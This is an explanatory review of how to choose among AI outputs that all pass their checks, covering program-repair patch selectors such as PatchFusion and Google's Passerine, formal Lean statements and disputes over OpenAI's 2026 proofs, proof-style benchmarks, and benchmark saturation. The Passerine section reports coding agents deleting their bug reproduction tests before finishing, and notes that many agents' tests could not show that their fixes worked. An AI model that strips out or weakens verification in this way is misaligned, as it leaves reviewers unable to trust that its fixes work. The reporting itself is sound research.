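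Yang and colleagues' method, PatchFusion, can get past that limit on individual bugs because it doesn't have to return one of the candidates unchanged. It first groups patches that touch related files and similar names in the code, and picks a representative from the best-supported group. Then it splits the patches into small edits, keeps compatible edits that recur in several candidates, and drops unsupported ones. It uses no test results or language model, and the decision takes about 3 milliseconds per bug once the patches are loaded and prepared.

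In one example, the web framework Django opened a database shell without passing on the user's environment settings. The fix required edits in two places, and all six candidates failed because each made only one of them. Each edit appeared in three candidates, so PatchFusion combined the two, and the result passed the official tests. Across the three benchmarks, this final combining step solved 5, 6 and 9 more bugs without losing any already solved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse when asked to write a combined patch than when it only had to choose a candidate, solving 317 bugs on Verified instead of 396. Of its combined patches, 96 could not be applied to the code.

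Agreement is useful evidence only if the attempts don't share a mistake. In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) warn of "consensus errors", in which many attempts arrive at the same plausible but wrong fix. Even when agents wrote and ran their own tests, 157 of 440 attempts produced a wrong patch. The EGSS system collects the debugging steps from all attempts, builds one larger test suite from them, and has three models vote on the patches that do well on it. With eight candidates from the model GLM-4.6, at least one patch was correct for 79.6% of the Verified tasks. The system selected a correct patch for 74.6% of the tasks, compared with 71.0% for an earlier selection method on the same candidates.

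All these comparisons measure how often a rule finds a patch that passes the benchmark's tests. If every candidate already passes, any rule that returns one of them unchanged gets a perfect score, whether or not a maintainer would merge that patch. The figures are therefore little help in choosing a rule when all the candidates pass. In the Django example, PatchFusion also dropped the tests that some candidates had added, because no other candidate contained the same ones. The benchmark doesn't penalize dropping tests, though a maintainer might object to it.

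### A shortest-patch rule that threw away tests

*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes Passerine, a system that Google's developers use to repair bugs reported inside the company. Passerine makes several attempts at each bug and removes patches that don't build, fail tests, look suspicious under simple rules or don't meet requirements that a language model has inferred. To choose among the remaining patches, it groups them by their text, ignoring differences in spacing and variable names, and takes one from the largest group. If groups tie, it takes the patch with fewer lines. A developer then reviews the selected patch.

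The developers who reviewed these patches strongly preferred a fix that came with a bug reproduction test. Such a test fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is gone, so it gives the reviewer evidence that the fix works and catches the bug if it returns. But when the agent began to produce such tests, the selector often discarded the patches that contained them.

Suppose ten patches contain the same fix. Four have no test and are identical, so they form a group of four. The other six each include a test, but each test is worded differently, so they form six groups of one. The selector returns a patch without a test, although most of the patches include one. Now suppose that only one of the ten lacks a test. Every group has one member, so the tie-break picks the shortest patch, which is very likely the one without a test.

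The selector was built when patches contained only fixes. Both rules were reasonable then, because a vote over the text was a vote over the fix, and extra lines were often spurious. Adding tests to the patches changed what the rules measured, though nobody at Google had decided that tests were undesirable. The selector still ran without errors and returned patches that passed every check, so nothing in its output would have alerted a developer who saw only the selected patch.

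The discarded tests were also evidence of which fixes were likely to work. When Cheng and colleagues let the agent write the fix and the test in any order, 18% of all its patches contained a fix that passed the developer's test, which the agent never saw. The share was 44% among patches where the agent's test failed on the faulty code and passed on its fix.

Cheng and colleagues tried three replacements. The "dual-level" selector groups patches by their fix and by whether they include a test. In the first example, it would form a group of six with tests and a group of four without, and choose from the six. If only four had tests and six did not, it would still return a patch without a test. The "ranked" selector groups patches by the fix alone. Within the winning group, it ranks patches with tests first, then by length, so it returns a patch with a test even if just one of the ten has one.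 The third selector rejects every patch without a test.

They compared the selectors on 2,400 patches, 20 for each of 120 bugs. In the table, precision is the share of selected patches that were good. Recall is the share of bugs for which the selector found a good patch, counting only bugs with a good candidate. A good test fails on the faulty code and passes on the developer's fix.

| Selector | Good fix: precision / recall | Good fix and good test: precision / recall |
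|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.57 |
| Dual-level | 0.32 / 0.79 | 0.10 / 0.60 |
| Ranked | 0.31 / 0.76 | 0.16 / 0.71 |
| Reject patches without tests | 0.32 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.71 |

Cheng and colleagues favor the ranked selector. It doubles the share of selected patches that have both a good fix and a good test, but it finds a good fix for somewhat fewer bugs. Rejecting every patch without a test loses far more fixes. The ranked selector follows a deliberate trade-off rule. It prefers a fix with a test, accepts a fix alone, and otherwise returns nothing. The absolute numbers remain low, partly because the experiment included bugs that the live system would have declined to attempt. The experiment also didn't measure whether developers accept more of the patches that the new selector picks.

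A better selector can't help when no candidate includes a test, which was the most common failure Cheng and colleagues found. In the cases they inspected, the agent had usually written a test and then deleted it before finishing. In 77% of them it treated the test as temporary, and in the rest it couldn't get a broken test to work. They suggest giving the agent clearer instructions.

A selector that rewards tests also needs to check that they can show whether the fix works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow code and found no association between including a test and getting the fix merged. In most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. Google's new setup first runs each generated test on the faulty code and rejects the patch if the test doesn't fail.

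## Mathematical proofs that all pass the proof checker

A proof checker gives a stronger guarantee than a test suite, since a patch can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI model writes a theorem's statement and proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement holds in every case it covers.

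The kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. It also gives no reason to keep one correct proof over another. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance.

### Three versions of one theorem

A basic theorem of analysis says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of this theorem. In ordinary notation, for a compact set K and a function f that is continuous on K, they read:

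- Version A: if K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- Version B: there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- Version C: if K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Version A is the intended theorem. Version B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. Version C swaps "there is" and "for every", so x may depend on y, and choosing x = y proves it. As with the regular expressions, an example shows the difference between A and C. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, but the conclusion of version C still holds there. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed statements, and both A and C can be proved in it, so provability doesn't distinguish A from C.

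A similar error occurred in one of the most careful formalization projects, Flyspeck, which was Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes the error, which another mathematician noticed in 2017. The intended result bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, with the same constant c for all packings, but Hales's version let c depend on the packing.

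Mohammad and Sheikh tested ways to catch such errors on pairs of ordinary and formal statements, many deliberately altered. Checking that a statement is well formed caught 11.4% of the wrong ones. Flagging statements that Lean couldn't prove caught 41.2%, and an LLM judge caught 63.3%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2% to the first check, but its results table does not.) Their own method caught 89.6% while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful statements. It generates related facts, some of which should be enough to prove the theorem and some of which shouldn't, and uses Lean to test whether they are. This can detect Version C because even irrelevant facts are enough to prove it.

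Their definition of a faithful statement is too loose, however. It requires only that Lean be able to prove the candidate equivalent to a version mathematicians would accept. But any two statements that can each be proved in Lean are equivalent in this sense, so version C would count as faithful. The method works in practice only because each proof attempt is limited to 30 seconds, which is long enough to derive version C from almost anything but too short to prove a hard theorem from scratch.

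The same score can help choose among several formal versions. One AI translator got 19.4% of statements wrong. The error rate fell to 10.3% when it wrote four versions of each statement and Mohammad and Sheikh's system either took the one with the best score or asked for a repair.

### Who checks the statement?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can prove that a formal statement matches an informal idea, because the program would need a second formal version of the idea to compare with the first, and someone would then have to check the second version. This seems right, but it only rules out proof. Software can still provide good evidence that a statement matches the idea, and a person's reading is also only evidence.

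One way to gather such evidence is to translate the Lean statement back into English. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model translates it literally, with instructions to keep any errors, and a second model compares the result with the original. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) instead shows the paper's author each formal assumption next to the sentence it came from and marks the ones that the paper leaves implicit, so the author can confirm them without reading the proof. The most thorough approach is to read everything the statement depends on. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that one of the original theorem's authors helped the team check the statement and all its definitions, down to Lean's basic terms.

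A formal statement can also be faithful but narrower than its announcement. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers arguing against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean checked only one of the infinitely many counterexamples the papers claim, though one is enough to disprove the conjecture.

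### A rewritten proof and ten checked ones

Two OpenAI releases in 2026 gained acceptance in different ways. The first, on May 20, concerned a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected this maximum to grow like n^(1+o(1)), meaning that the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this rate by a polynomial factor, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

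Within a day, five mathematicians, including W. T. Gowers and Will Sawin, published a version they had checked and rewritten for human readers. They also traced its main ideas to earlier work. This was feasible because the original construction was short, at under five pages according to Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*. Sawin later worked out an explicit constant.

On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results, this time with a complete Lean proof of each. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, about a quarter of one percent of the total. Since Lean's kernel has already checked the proofs, a reader who only wants to know what is true can skip them and read the statements.

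The statements contain 218 definitions written for the release, which a reader also has to check. Many people have read and used the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, but not these new ones. The statement on groups needs only three new definitions, while the one on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that matters for cryptography, needs 40, including its own version of a Turing machine. OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system, not a human expert, reviewed it. OpenAI put the computing cost at under $2,000 per problem, but an expert who reads both the mathematics and Lean might need days to check one of the harder statements.

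Kallel and El Louadi attribute the quick acceptance in May to the five human readers, and the dispute in August to the lack of such readers. That is plausible, but they have only two cases to go on, and the cases differ in other ways. The May release was a single short argument, while the August one covered ten problems from several fields, and only one of the ten results was disputed.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

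That result disproves a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups. A group is a set with a well-behaved multiplication, such as the symmetries of an object. Mathematicians can build a larger structure, called the group von Neumann algebra, from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens if the group meets two conditions. The first, ICC, requires the group to be infinite and every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. The second, property (T), restricts how the group can act on Hilbert spaces. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of different groups that meet both conditions and all give the same algebra.

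A day later J. L. Nielsen posted a critique. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026) reports that Nielsen traced the 37,000 lines of Lean code and concluded that one of the groups met neither condition, partly because the lemmas about ICC were about a transformed object, not the group itself. Kallel and El Louadi report that commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory, that its text appeared to be machine-generated, and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Kallel and El Louadi still described the dispute as unresolved at the end of August.

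But the ICC objection can't be right in that form. By Kallel and El Louadi's own account, the formal statement explicitly requires ICC and defines it in the standard way. If the lemmas had covered a different object, the kernel would have rejected the proof. The theorem is that groups with the required properties exist, so it doesn't depend on whether the groups in the code match the description in the accompanying paper.

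The critique could be right only if a definition were faulty. Kallel and El Louadi mention one worth checking, the statement's version of property (T), which considers only Hilbert spaces up to a certain size. This limit is harmless for countable groups such as these, because if a larger space violated the condition, countably many of its vectors would generate a small subspace that violated it too.

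The disproof of the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's files. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026), drafted before OpenAI's announcement, gives a different pair of groups, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another pair. In September, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem, although only one assessment covered the Connes result.

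People were still sharing Nielsen's critique in mid-September, when theHigherGeometer (2026) posted its abstract, which includes the sentence "The conjecture remains open". But Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, now lists the conjecture as disproved. In November, Curda, Hua and Slutsky (2026), in *C\*-algebras constructed using acyclic groups*, cited Zhou's and OpenAI's work among recent breakthroughs in their field. The dispute about the conjecture is over, but OpenAI's stronger result, the infinite family, still rests on its own proof, which the kernel has accepted.

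### Comparing correct proofs

Even the right statement may have many correct proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark for comparing them. It contains 382 high-school-level competition problems, and the main comparison covers 13 models. The models write their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so no formal proof checker verifies them. A proof counts as correct if it reaches the known answer and a language model finds the reasoning complete. In a test on 200 solutions, this filter was right 93.5% of the time.

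ProofRank compares two models only on problems that both have solved. This restriction is essential because a wrong proof can easily be short and simple. When Petrov and colleagues included wrong proofs, the most accurate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost 375 points on conciseness, while several weaker models gained.

The benchmark has five measures:

- Conciseness is the absence of padding. A language model shortens the proof as far as possible without changing the argument. The compressibility ratio is the number of words in the original divided by the number in the shortened version, and a lower ratio means a more concise proof.
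- Computational ease is the extent to which a proof avoids long calculations and case-by-case checks.
- Cognitive simplicity is how easy the argument is to follow.
- Diversity is how much a model varies its technique over four attempts at the same problem. Petrov and colleagues measure it by entropy, which is zero if all the correct attempts use one technique.
- Adaptivity is how often a model can give a correct proof using a technique that the user has asked for.

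A 300-word proof that shrinks to 100 words has a compressibility ratio of 3. A 600-word proof that shrinks to 500 has a ratio of 1.2, so it counts as more concise even though it is twice as long. If two ratios differ by no more than 10% of the larger one, the proofs tie. An LLM judge, which may be biased, compares proofs on computational ease and cognitive simplicity.

Petrov and colleagues convert these comparisons into ratings like those of chess players. The 13 models differed most in conciseness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1973 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 165, which means the first should win about 99% of comparisons between them. Gemini's proofs were on average about 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. On cognitive simplicity, the highest and lowest models were only 242 points apart, which corresponds to the higher one winning 65% of the time. Accuracy correlated only weakly with four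 of the five style measures, at between 0.2 and 0.4. Its correlation with the fifth, adaptivity, was 0.89, but adaptivity includes getting the proof right.

Petrov and colleagues say that adaptivity is the only measure with a preferred direction, because someone who asks for a technique wants the proof to use it. For the other measures, the preferred direction depends on the reader. An expert may want a compressed argument, while a student needs the steps that an expert can fill in. Long calculations are tedious to check, but they are often more rigorous and less likely to skip a small step. A simple argument reaches more readers but may contain fewer new ideas. Even diversity has a drawback, since a model that always uses the same technique gives more reproducible results. Often, then, each of two correct proofs is better on some measures, and the person who will use them has to decide how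 to weigh those measures.

Users can also ask for a style in advance, but this tends to lower accuracy. The table shows how different instructions affected 11 models. The rating change is for the quality that the instruction targeted.

| Instruction | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy (points) | Largest loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier argument | +66 | −1.8 | 14.7 |
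| Harder argument | −262 | −1.1 | 11.8 |
| Less calculation | +250 | −2.3 | 13.4 |
| More calculation | −181 | +0.5 | 13.4 |
| Shorter, mild | +634 | −5.5 | 15.6 |
| Shorter, strong | +1114 | −10.9 | 31.7 |

Asking for short proofs lowered accuracy the most because models began to leave out necessary steps. Asking for several methods in one answer raised the average number of distinct methods from 1.78 to 2.39 but lowered accuracy by a median of 11 points. Stating a preference in the prompt therefore changes how many candidates pass as well as what they look like. Someone who can run more attempts may do better to generate proofs without stating the preference, then use it to choose among the correct ones.

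ProofRank rates proofs using proxy measures, and it doesn't show that readers learn more from the proofs it rates highly. Petrov and colleagues leave studies of how readers see the proofs to later work.

### When a shorter proof is better

Lean makes it possible to shorten a proof while keeping it correct, because it rejects any version that leaves out a necessary step. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to shorten proofs this way. The model proposes many shorter versions of a proof, the system keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts, and the process repeats from that version. On two standard benchmarks, the proofs became 87% and 57% shorter on average. One proof of a Putnam competition problem shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76.

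Machine-written proofs can clearly be cut a lot. Gu and colleagues mention one, a Lean proof of an olympiad problem, that runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as the same argument in ordinary language. Shorter proofs often run faster too. But length is only a proxy for clarity, and the shortest proof may leave out the argument a reader wanted to see.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues present three Lean proofs, all of which pass the checker, of a proposition from Euclid's *Elements* that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts off a piece of it equal to the shorter side, and derives a contradiction. The shortest Lean proof instead compares the triangle with its own mirror image. The second, from an earlier project, follows Euclid's outline but leaves many steps to an automatic procedure. The third, their own, follows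 Euclid sentence by sentence.

The mirror-image proof is arguably the most elegant of the three, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Euclid's own argument works. Mao, Zhong and colleagues formalized the first three books of the *Elements* in the third style and found at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the translated text. In 127 blinded reviews, people preferred the group's proofs 2.89 times as often as the earlier project's.

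### What is an unread proof worth?

In April 2025, before machines were proving famous conjectures, the mathematician Heather Macbeth (2025) gave a talk called *Proofs and the tools they use*. Macbeth imagined that mathematicians could soon prove lemmas at the push of a button, and asked, "What if these proofs are terrible?" Such tools might impede understanding instead of helping it. The talk compared AI-written Lean proofs with cleaned-up versions. Much of one AI proof was irrelevant, and the models made poor use of Lean's automation. Macbeth thought the best style, which is hard to write but easy to read, was a few steps that each call a standard algorithm for a clear purpose, rather than every small step written out.

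In 2023 Alex Kontorovich described a nightmare, also mentioned in the talk, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines that no human can understand. Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. *ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean proofs, cites this proof. People will need a much shorter account to learn its ideas, though its length doesn't show that they are beyond human understanding.

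DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go much further than Macbeth. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, simplifying and using it. DeMillo and Lipton now object to OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, 162 of them checked in Lean. In their view, a machine proof that nobody can read is not a proof. They argue that it tells a reader only whether the result was verified, and that a flood of such proofs uses up the attention mathematicians need for better work.

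The proof checker's acceptance of the proof doesn't explain why Connes's conjecture fails, but Zhou explains it in a paragraph. Each group in the counterexample contains a commutative part, and the group's algebra depends only on how the rest of the group acts on a probability space built from that part. The algebra therefore loses some information about how the commutative part multiplies. In OpenAI's basic example, one group contains an element that first returns to the identity at its fourth power and the other doesn't, so the groups differ even though their algebras are the same. Mathematicians can look for other cases where this idea works.

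Still, a single bit can be very useful, and anyone who was trying to prove Connes's conjecture can now stop. Mathematicians have also built on some of the machine arguments. Another of the August results was the first example of a non-sofic group, one that permutations of finite sets can't approximate. Mathematicians had looked for one for more than 25 years, according to the Rényi Institute. Within weeks, Sienicki and Sienicki report, Fournier-Facio had used the same technical criterion to build a different kind of example, and Kun and Thom had derived further ones. MathWorld's *Soficity Conjecture* adds that Kun and Thom strengthened part of the argument. DeMillo and Lipton say such proofs can't support this kind of reuse. These cases show that some of the proofs contain useful ideas, but not that most of the 722 manuscripts do.

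DeMillo and Lipton also worry about definitions. Euler's formula says that the vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excludes such cases. But this example seems at least partly an argument for formal proof. Lean would have required a definition at the start, and the theorem would have been impossible to prove with a definition that included the picture frame. The remaining danger is a definition that makes the theorem true but uninteresting, as in version C of the maximum theorem.

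Their third objection is that the checker is software and can have bugs. They cite invalid proofs that Lean accepted in the summer of 2026 because of bugs. These bugs are a reason to use more than one checker, as OpenAI's August release allows. Once someone fixes a bug, a computer can recheck old proofs, which is much harder to arrange with human referees.

DeMillo and Lipton report that Terence Tao takes a more moderate position. Tao worries that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. This could happen even if every solution is correct. DeMillo and Lipton's example gives some reason for hope, since Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after the first proof, and mathematicians valued it highly. It is hard to predict whether people will still put in that effort when a machine has solved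 hundreds of problems at once.

Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so a library can accept an ugly proof now and replace it later without breaking the theorems that depend on it. Correcting a wrong statement is much harder once other results rely on it. Experts with little time should therefore probably read the statements first, then the proofs that seem likely to contain an idea worth learning.

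## Benchmarks that every leading model passes

The candidates can also be AI models. Someone choosing a model for a job will probably look at benchmark scores first, but the leading models' scores are now often too close to separate them. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, five leading models of 2025 scored 99.2%, 99.0%, 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.2%. The first missed four problems and the last two missed nine each, a difference too small to be much of a reason to prefer one model. The two that tied may also have missed different problems.

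*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because the scores of better models may still differ later.

When every leading model passes a benchmark that covers a task well, those models have mastered the task, and a buyer who needs nothing else can take the cheapest one. Saturation becomes a problem when the models still differ in ways that matter to the buyer and the scores no longer reflect those differences.

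### The saturation index

To measure how alike the top scores are, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best models and divide the gap between first and fifth by its standard error, an estimate of how much the gap would vary by chance. With *s*₁ and *s*₅ as the two scores, written as fractions, and *n* as the number of questions:

SE = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ]

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

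saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. For Math-500, the standard error is √(0.0256 / 22.4), or about 0.034. The gap is 0.010, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. If five models instead scored 90%, 84%, 78%, 73% and 70% on the same number of questions, the gap would be 0.20, because only the highest and lowest scores affect the index. The standard error would be 0.116, so R would be 1.73 and the index would be 0.05.

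This formula for the standard error divides by √*n* instead of the usual *n*. Akhtar and colleagues made the change so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would not look unsaturated merely because of their size. With the usual formula, the index for Math-500 falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which moves it from the highest of the paper's five bands to the second lowest. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks they studied stay in the same band under both formulas, although their ranking changes little (the rank correlation is 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

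The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling, which is the second half of the definition. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, so its scores may only have stagnated. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to several kinds of task. On the mathematics benchmarks with a high index, the best scores were nearly perfect, but on most writing benchmarks the top models had similar scores well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that a writing prompt leaves out information that no model can recover, such as the reader's taste. That is plausible, though noisy grading could produce the same pattern.

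### What predicts saturation

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which they call high or very high. Fourteen of these were at 0.9 or above.

They name a benchmark's age and its number of questions as the most consistent predictors of saturation. The evidence on age is modest. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those released in the past two years to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and that trend is not statistically significant by itself. The link with the number of questions comes at least partly from how the saturation index is calculated, because having more questions lowers the index even when the scores stay the same.

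Several features that might protect a benchmark from saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks with varied wording did not differ significantly from those built on templates. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Citation counts were no longer associated with saturation once the analysis accounted for age.

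Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The study found that benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age, and gave ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as an example. But many models have since scored 98.5% on the first version and several have scored above 90% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the official score table.

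### Comparing correct solutions

A score records only whether a model solved each task. The transcript also shows how, because it is the full record of the model's reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts can still be used to tell models apart when their answers are all correct.

The study used past releases to simulate saturation. It tried to predict the ability of eight models from late 2025 and eight from early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each group, seven or eight models from the preceding half-year served as references. Tasks that the three strongest reference models had all solved counted as saturated. The study used the remaining, harder tasks only to measure each model's actual ability. It did this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates model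 ability and task difficulty together. On the resulting scale, most models from early 2026 score between 1 and 2, and those from 2023 score around −1 or lower.

An LLM judge then received a saturated task with two correct transcripts, each from a different model, and had to pick the more capable model. It judged every pair in both orders, since judges may favor whichever transcript comes first. It received no failed attempts and none of the harder tasks. The judge was one of the three strongest reference models, so it was often weaker than the models it judged.

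The study then converts these verdicts into ability estimates. The judge first compares reference models of known ability with each other, which shows how strongly its preference grows with a difference in ability. Suppose that each unit of ability adds 2 to the log odds of winning, and that a new model beats a reference with an ability of 0.5 in 74 of 100 comparisons. With one added to both wins and losses to avoid extreme values, the log odds are ln(75/27) = 1.02, so the new model's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.02/2, or about 1.01. The study combines such estimates across references and benchmarks, and gives some weight to the average ability of the references.

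One physics problem was to find the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model stated the standard result in a few lines, and the stronger one derived it. The judge gave both transcripts a 6 when it rated them separately on a scale of 1 to 10. When it compared them directly, it chose the stronger model's transcript whichever came first, because of the derivation. But the derivation contained a false statement about a sum of squares, which the judge never mentioned. The judge was right about which model was stronger, but a model that merely writes out more steps might win such comparisons too.

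### How good were the predictions?

Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26. A baseline that used only scores had an error of 1.37, which is 5.3 times as high. The baseline gave every new model the average ability of the reference models, because perfect scores on the saturated tasks can't distinguish one model from another.

Three other methods did less well than pairwise judging. Predictions from simple features, such as length and the number of hedging words, had an error of 0.86. Separate ratings from 1 to 10 and text embeddings, which represent each transcript as a list of numbers, each had an error of 1.01. None of the three beat the baseline significantly on the study's main test, which also penalizes unstable predictions. On squared error alone, the embeddings and the ratings were significantly better than the baseline, but pairwise judging improved on it by much more.

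The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than those of six months earlier. Some of the improvement must come from detecting that a new generation is stronger, rather than from telling its members apart. On coding, the eight models from early 2026 had a variance of about 0.11 in the study's overall ability estimates, and the mean squared error of pairwise judging on them was also 0.11. Predicting the group's average for all eight would have done about as well. The late-2025 models had a much higher variance, about 0.62, and the error on them was only 0.17. The method can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but there is much weaker evidence that it can rank models of similar ability, which is what a buyer usually needs to do.

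The 5.3-fold figure also depends on a loose definition of saturation. In the main analysis, a task counts as saturated if three earlier models solved it, even if some of the new ones fail it. The analysis was repeated with only the tasks that every reference model and every new model had solved. The table's last two columns give the error of pairwise judging as a share of the baseline's error under each definition.

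| Subject | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error | Share of baseline, main definition | Share of baseline, all models solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | 33% | 118% |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | 32% | 81% |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 7% | 19% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 19% | 40% |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 | 19% | 49% |

Under the strict definition, which is closest to a true passing set, pairwise judging roughly halved the error overall. It still worked well in coding and cybersecurity, but did slightly worse than the baseline in science. Science transcripts are often short, so there may be little to compare between two correct ones, whereas two agents can approach a long coding task in very different ways.

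### Where the information was

To find out which parts of the transcripts mattered, the study judged them with the first, middle or last third removed. None of these cuts made a significant difference in mathematics or coding. In cybersecurity, removing the last third raised the error by 0.43 and removing the middle third raised it by 0.16. In science, only the middle third mattered.

Removing the models' reasoning raised the error more, from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science, though the increase in mathematics was not significant. Removing the record of tool use raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding, even though tool use makes up about half of the transcripts in both. Removing the models' ordinary messages made no significant difference in any field.

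This is a practical problem because companies usually hide the reasoning of their commercial models. The study therefore tested six such models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with their reasoning hidden. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six.

### When models change

The method's worst failure came in early 2025, with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The reference models and judges all dated from late 2024. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for three new models without this training and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The method underestimated the reasoning models' ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, about the gap between the best model of 2023 and a typical one of late 2025. Hiding the reasoning roughly halved the error, to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was probably not the whole cause.

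The study also ran ten tests in mathematics and science, covering five half-years from early 2024. Pairwise judging failed to improve on the baseline in four of them, including mathematics in early 2026. Adding more tasks did not reliably help and sometimes made the predictions worse, as one would expect if the judge repeats the same mistake. Older references also increased the error. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023.

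These failures are a serious weakness for safety work, one of the uses that *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* proposes for the method. Evaluators most need to recognize a new type of model that is much more capable than its predecessors, but in early 2025 the method made such models look much weaker than they were.

### Writing a harder test

The usual response to saturation is to replace the benchmark. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one model had scored 80% or more on 27 of them, a simpler threshold than the saturation index. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025. They also found that the companies tend to stop using a benchmark once their models do well on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes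 that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on Math-500 or MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. It adds that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may leave one out because of cost or because it looks bad.

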